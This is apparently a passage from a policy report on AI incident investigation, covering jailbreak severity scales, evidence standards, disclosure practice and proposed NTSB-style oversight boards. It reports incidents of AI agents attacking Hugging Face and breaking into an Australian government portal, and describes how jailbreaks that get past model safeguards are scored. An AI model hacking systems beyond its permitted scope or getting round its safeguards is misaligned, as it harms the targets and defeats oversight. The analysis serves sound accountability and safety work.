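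Rule 707 would not help much with the cases described here. It would apply only in federal courts, and both *Raine* and California's lawsuit are in state court. It also concerns machine output that stands in for expert analysis, so a lawyer who offers a transcript just as a record of what ChatGPT told a user would still only need to show that the transcript is genuine.

### Delay, settlements and silence

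Delay is more damaging in AI cases than in most others because the product changes so quickly. OpenAI has withdrawn GPT-4o from ChatGPT since the Raines sued, so investigators could replay the conversations faithfully only if the company kept the version and settings from early 2025.

A court can also dismiss a case before examining the facts. OpenAI asked a court to dismiss a family's lawsuit over a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. The company argued that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. If a judge accepts such an argument at the outset, the lawsuit will not establish what ChatGPT contributed.

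More often the parties settle. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) explains that a defendant with a good legal case can still face wide discovery into its design decisions and internal tests, and may settle because jury awards are unpredictable. In January 2026 Google and the chatbot company Character.AI settled several families' lawsuits over harm to teenagers and did not disclose the terms. A family may well prefer money and privacy to years of litigation, but a private agreement leaves the public with two opposing accounts. Documents that the parties exchanged in discovery but never filed in court usually stay secret.

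The threat of a lawsuit can also discourage companies from writing things down. Many have their lawyers hire the investigators after a breach, hoping that legal privilege will keep the findings from the other side. But in 2020 a federal court made the bank Capital One hand over a report by the security company Mandiant on a breach of the bank's systems, because it would have needed such a report even without a lawsuit. CrowdStrike assisted OpenAI's lawyers on the Hugging Face attack, which may raise the same question of whether privilege applies.

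OpenAI's openness may now count against it. California alleges in its complaint that about 700 agents attacked Hugging Face, the same figure as in the METR report that OpenAI had invited. Lawyers at other developers will surely notice, but saying little is also risky, since California is suing partly over what OpenAI allegedly failed to disclose.

On the evidence so far, investigators have obtained more material, and sooner, with a company's consent than through legal compulsion. METR's researchers had transcripts from most of the agents involved within three weeks of OpenAI agreeing to give them access, while California alleges that it still had very little nearly seven weeks after its subpoena. But California could ask about other incidents, which were off limits to METR under OpenAI's terms.

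## Standards for proof and for the severity of a jailbreak

Jurors in a civil case have to decide only whether a claim is more likely true than not. Officials deciding whether to restrict an AI model and developers deciding whether to withdraw one have no such standard. They need to judge how sure they are that a jailbreak works as described and, separately, how much harm it could do if it does, since a jailbreak's severity doesn't depend on how well it has been proven.

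People mixed up proof and severity in the argument over Fable 5. David Sacks stressed that a highly credible partner had found the jailbreak, which was a reason to believe that it existed but not that it was dangerous. In its 12 June statement, Anthropic questioned both the proof, complaining that it had received only verbal evidence, and the severity, calling the jailbreak narrow. By the end of the month, the company had accepted that the technique got past its safeguards, so the remaining dispute was mostly about severity.

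The existence of a jailbreak shows little by itself. In June 2026 Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, proved that no finite set of guardrails can stop every hostile prompt, according to Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* Somebody therefore has to decide which jailbreaks are serious.

### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

In early July 2026 Anthropic published a draft of the Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale, a shared scale it was working on with other companies. It covers jailbreaks that help with hacking. The levels are CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Anthropic intends each level to be several times more serious than the one below.

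An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes:

- Capability gain is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond the tools they already have. The top score, 4, is for expert-level output, or output that greatly speeds up experts, with severe consequences if someone misuses it. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and an expert has to sort through it.
- Breadth is the number of different targets and kinds of attack the technique works on. If it works on only one vulnerability, it scores 0.
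- Ease of weaponization is how little work it takes to turn the technique into an attack, once the attacker has the recipe. A single prompt that works the first time scores high.
- Discoverability is how easily an attacker could get the recipe. A public technique gets full marks. One that takes months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter keeps confidential, gets 0.

Capability gain concerns skill at hacking and ease of weaponization concerns skill at prompting, so a jailbreak that only a brilliant prompter can use could still add nothing to that person's hacking ability.

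The assessor adds the four scores, and the total determines a provisional level. But if the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the finding is CJS-0, no matter how easy or well known the technique is. The assessor can raise the provisional level but never lower it. Anthropic suggests raising the level if the jailbreak has produced something alarming (such as a new critical flaw in widely used software), cannot be fixed soon, or becomes much worse when combined with other known jailbreaks.

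Adding the scores makes more sense if the scale is logarithmic, which Anthropic says it is "in spirit", because adding points then multiplies the risks. If every point meant three times the risk (an invented figure), two points on one axis and three on another would mean 3² × 3³ = 3⁵ times the risk. This reflects how a technique that is both powerful and public is far more dangerous than either quality alone would suggest. A score of 0 on such a scale multiplies the risk by one and doesn't remove it, but the separate rule for zero capability gain makes up for that.

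Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, describes Anthropic's examples from both ends of the scale. A publicly shared prompt that disables safety behaviour across many offensive tasks is rated CJS-4. Help with SQL injection, an old technique for inserting commands into a website's database, is rated CJS-0 if the example comes from common tutorials.

### Log4Shell in 2021 and today

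Log4Shell was a flaw in Log4j, a free logging tool built into a vast number of programs. It became public in December 2021 and let attackers run their own code on other people's servers. Anthropic uses it in hypothetical examples where someone jailbreaks a model and the model finds the flaw.

A jailbreak that got a model to find Log4Shell in December 2021 would have been severe, because the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool could find the flaw then. The same output today would make the jailbreak CJS-0, because every scanner detects the flaw and the gain would be zero.

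The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), the standard score for software flaws, works differently. FIRST, a US non-profit, owns the system, which rates flaws from 0 to 10, as Intigriti's *Rethinking CVSS scoring systems amidst AI safety and security* explains. The base score depends on factors such as whether an attacker can use the flaw over a network, whether they need a password, and how much data or control they gain. Publishing a better scanner changes none of these factors. Log4Shell, for example, still has the maximum score of 10 it received in 2021.

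Unlike a CVSS base score, which describes the flaw, a CJS level describes how much the jailbreak adds to what attackers can do at a given time. Two careful assessors could rate the same jailbreak differently just because they assessed it six months apart. A CJS level is of little use in a dispute without a date and a list of the tools the assessor compared.

### Scoring the Fable 5 finding twice

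The table below applies the scale to the technique Amazon reported, first using Anthropic's account of the facts and then using the account unnamed officials gave Fox Business. The scores are illustrative, not official ratings.

| | Anthropic's account | The officials' account |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 0: weaker models could do the same work | 4: the technique gave access to Mythos 5's full cyber abilities |
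| Breadth | Not needed | High: full access would cover many kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | Not needed | Unclear: Katie Moussouris described several manual steps |
| Discoverability | Not needed | 0 if trusted companies kept it secret; higher if others could easily find it |
| Level | CJS-0 | Above CJS-0, and possibly much higher |

The two sides disagree about nearly everything, but the result depends mainly on the first row, the gain. How easy the technique was to use and how many companies knew about it matter a lot if the gain is 4, but not if it is zero. If the six companies that the officials mentioned each found the technique independently within three days of the launch, it can't have been very hard to discover.

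Anthropic's score of zero for gain is open to doubt. According to Mitchell, a technique can also count as severe if it greatly reduces the time or expertise that an attack needs. If Haiku 4.5 needed many more attempts than Fable 5 to write the exploit, the gain might be 1, and the assessor would then have to score the other axes. Moussouris supports Anthropic on the vulnerabilities. In Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders*, she wrote that other frontier models would find the same bugs, but she based this on expert judgement rather than a test.

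The officials' score of 4 is even less well supported without an example of a harder task that the technique unlocked. The draft also doesn't specify who must look for such an example. The developer is in the best position to try harder tasks but has the least reason to do so, and a reporter who demonstrates a jailbreak on an easy task may get a zero for a technique that would have worked on a hard one.

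Anthropic's own rules are also in some tension. The same post sorts cyber requests into four categories, from prohibited to benign. Fable 5 should refuse requests in the "high-risk dual use" category. That category includes finding vulnerabilities only if other widely available models can't easily find them, but it includes exploit development without that exception. Fable 5 should therefore refuse to write an exploit that any model can write, yet a jailbreak that produces that exploit scores zero. The rules are consistent, because a company may want to block more than it considers dangerous, but the difference helps explain how an official could see a safeguard fail on a forbidden task and conclude that the failure was serious.

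### Lessons from CVSS

Deciding how to respond to a problem takes more than a severity score. For years, US federal agencies had to fix software flaws by deadlines that depended on CVSS scores. Resilient Cyber reports that CISA, the American cyber defence agency, has replaced those rules with a decision procedure called SSVC (Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization). CVSS base scores don't account for whether anyone is using a flaw, whether the vulnerable computer is exposed to the internet, or what depends on it. The article cites research that found choosing which flaws to fix by CVSS severity alone was no better than choosing at random.

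Another system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a given flaw within 30 days. According to the article, it can give organisations the same protection for about an eighth of the work. No comparable system exists for jailbreaks, and one would be hard to build because evidence of jailbreak use is mostly in the developer's logs, whereas security companies can see attacks on software across many networks.

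The CJS scale also leaves out where the model is running. A jailbroken customer-service chatbot might say something embarrassing, while the same technique could let an attacker take over an agent that controls a company's servers. Resilient Cyber says a scale should account for what the model can access and do, but expects most organisations to skip that part, as they did with CVSS. A developer can't know every customer's set-up, so it seems reasonable for the developer to rate the technique and for each customer to assess the risk in their own set-up. A government considering a worldwide ban would have to consider the risk across all customers.

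### Who does the scoring

Anthropic drafted the scale while defending its own product, and its account of the facts produces the lowest level on that scale. This doesn't make the scale wrong, since the idea that a jailbreak matters only if it adds capability is sensible and much older than the dispute. But the company that judges how much capability a jailbreak adds largely determines its severity level.

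Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, and Adam Gleave, who runs the testing organisation FAR.AI, write in *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (2026) that developers grade reported jailbreaks themselves, often by rules the reporter can't see. They add that developers have a reason to grade jailbreaks low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood testing. Some developers may not grade them at all. Barton-Cooper says that in October 2025 he emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with redacted evidence of instructions for building a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply.

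Both of them nevertheless support the CJS scale, because a public rule is easier to challenge than a secret one. The ban on lowering a level helps too, as it stops a developer from calculating a 3 and announcing a 1. It doesn't stop the developer from choosing low scores in the first place. Barton-Cooper and Gleave therefore want an independent expert to hear appeals. If a developer overrules the expert, its leaders should have to approve that, and the override should appear in published statistics. This would be a cheap improvement. (Gleave's organisation tests models for developers, so it could benefit from more outside assessment, but the argument holds without him.)

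Another option is to let the government write the levels. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an American policy proposal, would have NIST, the national laboratories and the defence, intelligence and health agencies set hazard levels for AI, much as officials already do for nuclear sites and laboratories that handle germs. That would take the decision away from companies with products to sell. But the government was the other party to the dispute in June, so it would not have been a neutral judge. The proposal also grades models and the protection they need, so officials would still need a way to grade a particular jailbreak.

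Outsiders can also measure safeguards without using a severity scale. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), FAR.AI tested four leading models under identical conditions in July and estimated the cost to an attacker of reliably jailbreaking each one into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. A price is easier to compare between companies than a score for "ease", but it doesn't show how much the attacker gains from the jailbreak.

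### Rival scales and the Frontier Model Forum

The CJS scale has competitors, including AIVSS, a broader score for AI flaws under development at OWASP, a non-profit that publishes security guidance. Resilient Cyber, whose author is a founding member of the AIVSS project, recommends making jailbreak scoring part of AIVSS.

0DIN, a bug bounty programme for AI models, rates jailbreaks from 0 to 10. The formula in 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* is:

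Score = 10 × (0.25 × BV + 0.15 × BM + 0.3 × RT + 0.3 × FD)

BV is the share of tested vendors whose models the jailbreak affects, BM is the share of tested models it affects, RT is the share of subjects it works on, and FD measures how dangerous the outputs are. Each ranges from 0 to 1.

Suppose a jailbreak is as bad as possible on RT and FD but works on only one model out of 31, from one vendor out of five. Its 0DIN score is 10 × (0.25 × 1/5 + 0.15 × 1/31 + 0.3 + 0.3), or about 6.5. If the same technique worked on every model, it would score 10. Anthropic's CJS scale treats the attacker's gain as greatest when no other model can produce the output. If Amazon's prompts had got the same results from all the other models, the 0DIN score would have been higher and the CJS level closer to zero. 0DIN's approach is suited to measuring how widespread a weakness is, while Anthropic's is suited to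 deciding whether to take one product off the market.

In November the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, proposed its own rating system, which Ferreira (2026) compared to CVSS in *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains, scope, and how easy*. The Forum's criteria are how much capability a jailbreak adds, how widely it works and how easy it is to use. They closely resemble Anthropic's, so the larger developers may be settling on one approach. Nobody would then need to translate between scales, but developers would still be writing the rules for their own products.

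### The moving baseline and many small gains

The Frontier Model Forum had already acknowledged that choosing a baseline is hard. Its *Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) called the choice an open question, and its *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) noted that a capability that is advanced today may later become common defensive practice.

Measuring severity against a moving baseline can reward carelessness. If one company releases a powerful model with weak safeguards, jailbreaks of every similar model count as less severe, although the world has become more dangerous. A developer can also lower the measured risk of its newest model's jailbreaks by selling older models that do the same things. Anthropic's comparison included its own Opus 4.8 and Haiku 4.5.

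The gain over other available models is still the right measure for deciding whether to restrict one model, because taking Fable 5 away from an attacker who can use GPT-5.5 for the same job achieves very little. To judge whether AI in general has made attacks too easy, officials also need a fixed baseline, such as what a hacker could do without any AI. Assessors could easily report both figures.

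They should also say what "available" means. Opus 4.8 has safeguards too, so a fair comparison would show what it does for an attacker who hasn't jailbroken it.

Jailbreaks that each help only a little can also add up to a large gain. If an attack has five steps and a novice has a 50% chance of completing each one, the chance of completing all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. A jailbreak that raises the chance on one step to 80% raises the overall chance to only 5%, so an assessor might reasonably rate its severity as low. Five such jailbreaks, one for each step, raise the overall chance to 0.8⁵, or about 33%, which is roughly ten times the original chance.

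Anthropic partly anticipated this by letting assessors raise the level when jailbreaks combine. A broad technique that covers several steps would score higher anyway. But it isn't clear that an assessor can raise a finding that stopped at zero. The five jailbreaks might also affect different companies' models, and then no single assessor would see them all. Barton-Cooper and Gleave report that the secrecy agreements in bounty programmes for chemical and biological jailbreaks don't make clear whether a researcher may tell a second developer about a technique that affects both developers' models. Anthropic's newer programme for cyber jailbreaks explicitly allows this.

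### A minimum evidence package

None of these scales helps much if the facts entered into them are wrong. The OECD's *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* (2025) is the best-known attempt to standardise incident reports. Its 29 criteria cover matters such as what happened, the type and severity of the harm, who was affected and which system was involved. A shared format lets governments count and compare incidents, but it is not a standard of proof, because a complete report can still be wrong.

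A claim about a jailbreak needs some things that a general incident form does not. Putting together the OECD's criteria, the recommendations of Ezell and colleagues on records, and the information an assessor needs for a CJS score gives a package of about six items:

- The claim, worded so that it could turn out to be false. "Fable 5 wrote a working exploit for this flaw" is such a claim, and "Fable 5 is unsafe" is not.
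- The exact model version and settings, including which safeguards were on and whether a different model answered any of the requests.
- The full transcript, with the failed attempts, the results of any tools, and every step that a person did by hand.
- The number of attempts and the number that worked.
- The results of giving the same tasks to other named models and tools, with the same number of attempts, and the date of the comparison.
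- The limits: what nobody tested, who chose the examples, and what the testers stood to gain.

People often leave out the number of attempts, which can change the meaning of a result. If a technique works 2% of the time, an attacker who can try it 100 times has an 87% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰). The same calculation applies to the comparison models.

Neither side in the Fable 5 dispute has published anything close to this package, and GAO's report on the four chatbots lacks the comparison with other tools.

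The package need not be public. A transcript that contains a working attack should go to the developer, and to an outside expert or agency if the developer disputes it. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that researchers keep full prompts and harmful outputs confidential but remain free to inform governments, and to describe their work in general terms once the developer has fixed the problem. Current rules are much stricter for the most dangerous subjects. Anthropic's bounty programme for biological and similar weapons forbids participants from disclosing jailbreaks without the company's consent, even after it has fixed them.

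### How much proof an action needs

It would be absurd to demand all six items before anyone picks up the phone. The proof that an action requires should depend on what the action costs and what it would prevent. In the simplest version, acting costs C whether or not the claim is true, and prevents harm H if it is true. With p as the probability that the claim is true, acting is worthwhile when:

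p × H > C, or p > C/H

Suppose that shutting down a model would cost its users $50 million and would prevent $1 billion of damage if a reported jailbreak is real (all figures here are invented). The shutdown is worthwhile if the report is more than 5% likely to be true. Asking the developer to search its logs might cost $100,000. If the search would prevent even a tenth of the damage, it is worthwhile when the report is more than 0.1% likely to be true, and a rumour is enough to meet that standard.

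H is the harm that the action would prevent, not all the harm an attacker might do. If attackers could do almost as much with other models, the shutdown might prevent only $40 million of damage. The required probability would then be 125%, so no amount of proof could justify the shutdown. If Anthropic was right that the capability gain was zero, the jailbreak was not a good reason to ban the model, even if the government was certain that it worked.

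C includes harm to security as well as money. Moussouris argues that restrictions on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 slowed down defenders while attackers carried on with open and foreign models. She doesn't quantify this, and the restrictions may also have reduced harm, because an attacker who switches to a weaker model may do less damage. But officials who count only the attacks they might prevent will set the standard of proof too low.

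Urgency can justify acting on less evidence when the harm might happen before better evidence arrives and the action is easy to undo. Both were arguably true on 12 June. But officials could have chosen a less disruptive measure than a worldwide shutdown, such as letting vetted organisations keep access, which they restored for Mythos 5 two weeks later.

This reasoning is easy to abuse because anyone can claim that H is enormous. If a disaster would be a thousand times as harmful as a shutdown, a 0.1% probability of disaster is enough to justify the shutdown, and nobody can tell 0.1% from 0.01% on the basis of a phone call. An official or a competitor could justify almost any restriction this way. The size of the possible harm therefore needs evidence too. For a jailbreak, this means at least one example of something dangerous that it unlocked and that other available tools can't do.

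The case for acting on thin evidence also gets weaker each day, because the restrictions do more harm the longer they last and investigators have had more time to find out what happened. The controls on Fable 5 lasted 18 days. Someone with the prompts and access to both models could probably have tried the technique on a set of harder tasks in the first two or three days. An emergency order could expire after a week unless the government gives the developer the evidence package and explains what it still needs to know.

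## Proposals for a neutral investigator of AI incidents

Even a complete evidence package needs somebody to judge it. In the Fable 5 dispute, Anthropic was defending a product and the Commerce Department was defending an order, so neither could expect the other to accept its verdict. Members of Congress have since proposed several government bodies to investigate AI incidents. They borrow mostly from two American models, the board that investigates transport accidents and a short-lived board that reviewed cyberattacks. (The earlier plans for a neutral body to attribute cyberattacks were international, and nobody carried them out.)

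### How the NTSB investigates a crash

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates the causes of aircraft crashes and of serious accidents on railways, roads, waterways and pipelines. The president nominates its five board members, and the Senate confirms them for five-year terms. No more than three may belong to the same political party.

The board's investigators can enter a crash site, inspect a company's records, and subpoena documents and testimony. They take charge of the wreckage and the flight recorders, so the airline and the manufacturer do not control the main evidence. The board then publishes what it considers the probable cause, along with recommendations. It cannot write rules or fine anyone. The Transportation Department must respond to its recommendations within 90 days but can reject them.

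On 29 January 2025 an army helicopter and an American Airlines jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, and 67 people died. The NTSB (2026) spent a year on the case, put over 19,000 pages of evidence in a public docket, and issued 74 findings and 50 recommendations. It also simulated the accident with a warning system that the jet had lacked, which is the same method as replaying an AI incident with one element changed. With that system, the crew would have received alerts about the helicopter 59 and 35 seconds before the collision.

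The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, and the Pentagon were among the bodies that received recommendations. The NTSB can therefore investigate the government as well as companies, which would have been useful in June 2026. But it cannot make anyone follow its recommendations. When a House bill left out much of what it had recommended, including a requirement for that warning system, its members could only write to Congress that they did not support the bill.

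The law also bars lawyers from using the board's reports in lawsuits for damages. This lets the board say what it thinks went wrong without deciding who pays, and it gives an engineer who admits a mistake to investigators a little less to fear. Lawyers may still use the investigators' factual reports, so a bereaved family can tell a jury what the flight recorder showed, but not what the board concluded from it.

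If the attorney general decides that a crash may have been an intentional crime, the NTSB has to let the FBI lead. An investigator of AI incidents would need a similar rule, and the question would arise more often because people frequently disagree about whether an AI incident involved an attacker.

### Companies as parties to an investigation

The NTSB does not employ an expert on every engine and cockpit, so it invites the organisations involved to take part as "parties". After an airline crash, the parties usually include the airline, the manufacturer and the pilots' union, and always include the FAA. They send technical staff and cannot have lawyers represent them. They help gather facts under the board's direction and can submit their own view of the cause, but they do not take part in the board's analysis.

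The NTSB can remove a party that breaks its rules from an investigation. In March 2018, a Tesla in Mountain View, California, left its lane and hit a barrier while Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, was steering, and the driver died. Tesla, a party to the investigation, published a statement saying that he had received several warnings earlier in the drive to put his hands on the wheel. The NTSB removed Tesla for releasing information before the board had checked it, although Tesla said it had left by choice. In its preliminary report, the board wrote that the warnings had come more than 15 minutes before the crash. Tesla's statement was true, but most readers would have assumed the warnings came closer to the crash.

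The board concluded in 2020 that Autopilot had steered the car towards the barrier because of its limitations, and that the driver had not reacted, probably because he was distracted by a game on his phone. It also blamed Tesla's weak monitoring of drivers' attention. The board therefore described one event as both careless use and a system failure, which a company facing a lawsuit has little reason to do.

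The party system did much worse after the loss of TWA Flight 800. The Boeing 747 exploded off Long Island on 17 July 1996, killing all 230 people on board. Many people suspected a bomb or a missile, and the FBI ran a criminal investigation for 16 months before announcing that it had found no evidence of a crime. In August 2000 the NTSB concluded that fuel vapour in the centre tank had exploded. It thought a short circuit was the most likely source of the spark but could not be certain.

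Boeing, a party to the investigation, had studied the heating of these tanks in 1980 for the air force's version of the 747. The NTSB did not receive that study until 1999, almost three years into its work. Boeing called this an oversight. RAND, which was then reviewing the party system at the board's request, warned at the end of 1999 that a company has a conflict of interest when it helps investigate a crash that people are suing it over. RAND still recommended keeping the parties because the board needed their knowledge, but it also recommended adding independent experts from universities and government laboratories.

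This arrangement resembles METR's visits to OpenAI, except that here the investigator, the NTSB, invites the companies and can remove them. But the Boeing study shows that the power to demand evidence is not enough. An investigator cannot ask for a document it doesn't know exists. METR's researchers discovered how much was missing only by checking OpenAI's transcripts against the message board, and an investigator of AI incidents would need to make such checks routinely.

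### The Cyber Safety Review Board

The second model, the Cyber Safety Review Board, was much weaker. President Joe Biden ordered its creation in 2021, and it started work in 2022. *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), from the Atlantic Council research group DFRLab, describes the board's task as investigating complex security failures and turning their lessons into recommendations. According to PubKGroup's *Biden Administration Establishes Cyber Safety Review Board*, the board could have up to 20 members from government and industry, and the Department of Homeland Security first appointed 15. Members kept their ordinary jobs. The board belonged to the department and could not issue subpoenas, so it relied on companies to cooperate.

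Its best-known report, from 2024, covered a break-in at Microsoft. In the spring of 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of 22 organisations, including that of the US commerce secretary. That September, Microsoft wrote that the key had probably leaked when a system crashed and saved a copy of its memory, which later reached a part of the network that the hackers could enter.

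By November Microsoft had told the board that it had no evidence of any saved copy containing the key. But it did not correct its public explanation until March 2024, after the board had repeatedly asked whether it planned to. The board concluded that the intrusion had been preventable and that nobody knew how the hackers had got the key.

A board without legal powers found that Microsoft had left an inaccurate account in public. It compared what Microsoft had published with what the company told it in private, which no outsider could have done. No other kind of evidence has tested a developer's public explanation of an AI incident so directly. No one has similarly checked xAI's account of the "unauthorized modification" to Grok's prompt. But the method worked because Microsoft cooperated. Microsoft could hardly refuse, given how much it sells to the government, but a smaller or more combative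 company might.

The most common objection to the board was that some of its members worked in the industry they were judging. Its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was an executive at Google, which competes with Microsoft. She stood aside from the Microsoft review, and Dmitri Alperovitch took her place. He had co-founded CrowdStrike, another Microsoft competitor, but had left it years before. Such ties always give a company unhappy with a report a reason to question the board's impartiality. They don't show that the findings were wrong, and Microsoft's own correction supports the most embarrassing one.

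The board's government members also had conflicts of interest, which drew less attention. Biden had ordered the board to begin with the SolarWinds intrusions, in which Russian spies breached several federal agencies. The board reviewed Log4Shell instead and never examined SolarWinds. A full review would have had to cover how well those agencies had protected themselves, and some of them had officials on the board.

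In April 2023 the department sent Congress a draft law to give the board a firmer basis. DHS's *A Bill To establish the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2023) would have had the board carry out "independent and impartial reviews and assessments" and let it start one by a two-thirds vote, without waiting for the president or the secretary. At a U.S. Senate hearing the following January, Herr (2024), who led the Atlantic Council's work on cyber policy, testified that the board was not yet in its final form and compared it with the first civil aviation investigators of the 1920s. Congress did not pass the law. In January 2025, on the new administration's first day, the department dismissed everyone on its advisory committees, including the board's members. The board was investigating Chinese intrusions into American telephone companies at the time, and its members never published a report on the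 intrusions.

### The AI proposals

The earliest proposals for handling AI incidents were mainly about collecting reports. In 2021 the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research centre at Georgetown University, urged the government to help companies share information about AI accidents and near misses. *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), a more detailed plan from the Federation of American Scientists, proposed a national hub to which companies, researchers and the public could report incidents voluntarily and in confidence. The hub would probably belong to NIST and cost $10 million to $25 million a year. Reports would state whether an incident "occurred organically or as the result of intentional misuse".

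That is the right question, but the person filing the report would answer it, and a developer and a victim might give opposite answers about the same event. The hub's staff could follow up on credible reports of threats, but Croxton and colleagues describe no power to compel replies, and they want the form to require as little information as possible so that companies will use it. The plan is good for finding out how often something happens, but much less suited to settling a dispute.

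The proposals became more ambitious in the summer of 2026. Mark Warner, a Democrat, introduced the *Secure Artificial Intelligence Development Act of 2026* (2026) in the U.S. Senate on 21 July. The bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board inside NIST, with members chosen by the heads of government agencies. AIP's tracking page for the bill, *Secure AI Development Act of 2026* (2026), lists no co-sponsors.

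Senator Ed Markey, also a Democrat, went further on 24 September, the day after OpenAI confirmed that its agent had broken into an Australian government portal. *New bill would create federal investigative body for AI-driven hacks* (Johnson, 2026) describes his plan for a Cybersecurity and AI Board of Investigations. The president would appoint its five members and the Senate would confirm them for five-year terms, with at most three from one party, as at the NTSB. The description of its work, "independent and impartial reviews and assessments", matches the 2023 draft law for the Cyber Safety Review Board word for word, so the plan more or less gives that board's job to a body structured like the NTSB.

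On 18 November, DiMolfetta (2026), in *Bipartisan bill would create cyber and AI review board amid series*, reported on a bill backed by members of both parties to create a review board for cybersecurity and AI. He linked the bill to a series of technology outages, whereas Markey was concerned about hacking by AI agents. Outages are a sensible subject for such a board because they do great damage and often involve no attacker. Support from both parties gives the bill a better chance of passing than Warner's or Markey's.

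Independent audits would serve a different purpose from a neutral investigator. OpenAI supports the part of the FRONTIER Act that would require such audits of the largest companies' models, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models*. An auditor checks whether a company is following good practice, which might prevent some incidents but does not explain one that has already happened.

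| | NTSB | Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–25 | Scientists' reporting hub | Markey's board |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power to compel | Subpoenas; entry to sites and records | None | None described | Subpoenas for witnesses |
| Who leads it | Five full-time members, confirmed by the Senate | Officials and industry experts, part-time | Probably NIST | Five members, confirmed by the Senate |
| Place in government | Independent agency | Homeland Security | Commerce Department, if at NIST | Would coordinate with the commerce secretary |
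| Technical staff | Its own investigators and laboratories | Mostly borrowed from the department | NIST's experts | Engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts |
| Legal fault | Finds none; courts cannot use its reports in damages suits | Found none | Would try to spare companies that report from retribution | Would find none |

None of the bills is law, and any that has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Johnson (2026), in *House Dems foreshadow an aggressive tone on AI, regulation*, reported that House Democrats promised at a hearing on 2 December to investigate AI companies in the new Congress. A new House caucus on AI safety has 26 founding members, seven of them Republicans. Smalley (2026), in *Lawmakers launch new AI safety caucus amid rising security concerns*, calls the number of Republicans notable because the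 White House firmly opposes regulating AI.

### Independence from companies and from the president

Markey argues that the public learns about AI incidents "piecemeal" because the companies control the investigations. His board would address this with subpoenas and its own staff. The engineers, malware analysts and forensic experts Johnson lists are the right people to trace an intrusion, but an AI investigator would also need people who can design and interpret replays. Most people with replay skills work for the companies under investigation or for small organisations such as METR, so some version of the party system is probably unavoidable.

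Subpoenas also have limits, as California's dispute with OpenAI shows. The NTSB gets cooperation more easily, probably in part because airlines and manufacturers deal with it for decades and want to take part in its investigations. A new board could not count on such cooperation at first and would need lawyers prepared to go to court.

The bills' sponsors have given less attention to independence from the administration. NIST, which includes the testing centre CAISI, is part of the Commerce Department, and Markey's board would coordinate with the commerce secretary, who signed the letters on Fable 5 in June 2026. Croxton and colleagues reasonably preferred NIST in 2024 because it does not enforce rules, but its parent department does. Anthropic would have had good reason to doubt a report on the June order from an office that answered to the official responsible for it.

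The first federal aviation accident investigators, in 1926, also belonged to the Commerce Department, which regulated aviation at the time. Congress gave the National Transportation Safety Board its present independence only in 1975, 49 years later, on the grounds that an investigator had to be "totally separate and independent" from other agencies.

This independence has limits. In May 2025 President Donald Trump dismissed the NTSB's vice-chairman, Alvin Brown, although the law lets a president remove members only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The NTSB continued its work, including the inquiry into the collision near Washington, whereas the dismissals at the Cyber Safety Review Board ended that board's work. Fixed terms, a separate budget and permanent staff make an investigation harder to stop.

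### Protection from liability

Markey's board, like the NTSB, would assign no legal fault, but a law also bars the use of NTSB reports as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Without such a law, a plaintiff's lawyer could quote to a jury a report's finding that a company ignored three alarms, even if the report never used the word "fault". Companies would then probably send lawyers to every interview.

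Sealing everything an investigator received would be unfair to victims and would let a developer hide evidence by handing it over. The Raines, for example, needed their son's conversations to make their case. The NTSB's rule is a decent compromise because it keeps the board's conclusions out of damages suits but leaves the underlying facts available to everyone. It would also suit AI cases because a jury would have to examine the logs and replays for itself instead of deferring to an official finding on the cause.

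### Is there enough of a record?

One objection to copying the NTSB is that the evidence in an AI incident is easier to lose or secretly alter than the wreckage of a crash. Much of it is data that passes through a company's servers, and the company might delete it after 30 days or never store it.

Regulators ordered airlines to install flight recorders, and lawmakers could require similar records for AI. The AI Kill Switch Act, which Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, proposed in July, would require companies to preserve forensic records, including a model's weights. Its main purpose, according to Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), is to let the Department of Homeland Security order companies to slow down or shut off dangerous systems. The rule on records may well be more useful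 in ordinary cases. It would matter most for models that the public never sees, such as the one OpenAI locked away after the attack on Hugging Face.

With the right records, an AI investigator could also replay an incident many times, which the NTSB cannot do with an aircraft accident. The difficulty therefore has more to do with who must keep which records, and for how long, than with the nature of AI.

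The evidence may also be in another country. When an aircraft crashes abroad, an international agreement lets the country where it happened lead the investigation and gives the countries of the airline and the manufacturer a right to take part. If a similar agreement covered AI, Australia could have led an inquiry into the Medicare portal breach, with American investigators helping it get OpenAI's records. Without one, Australian officials depended on what OpenAI offered.

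### Secrets and publication

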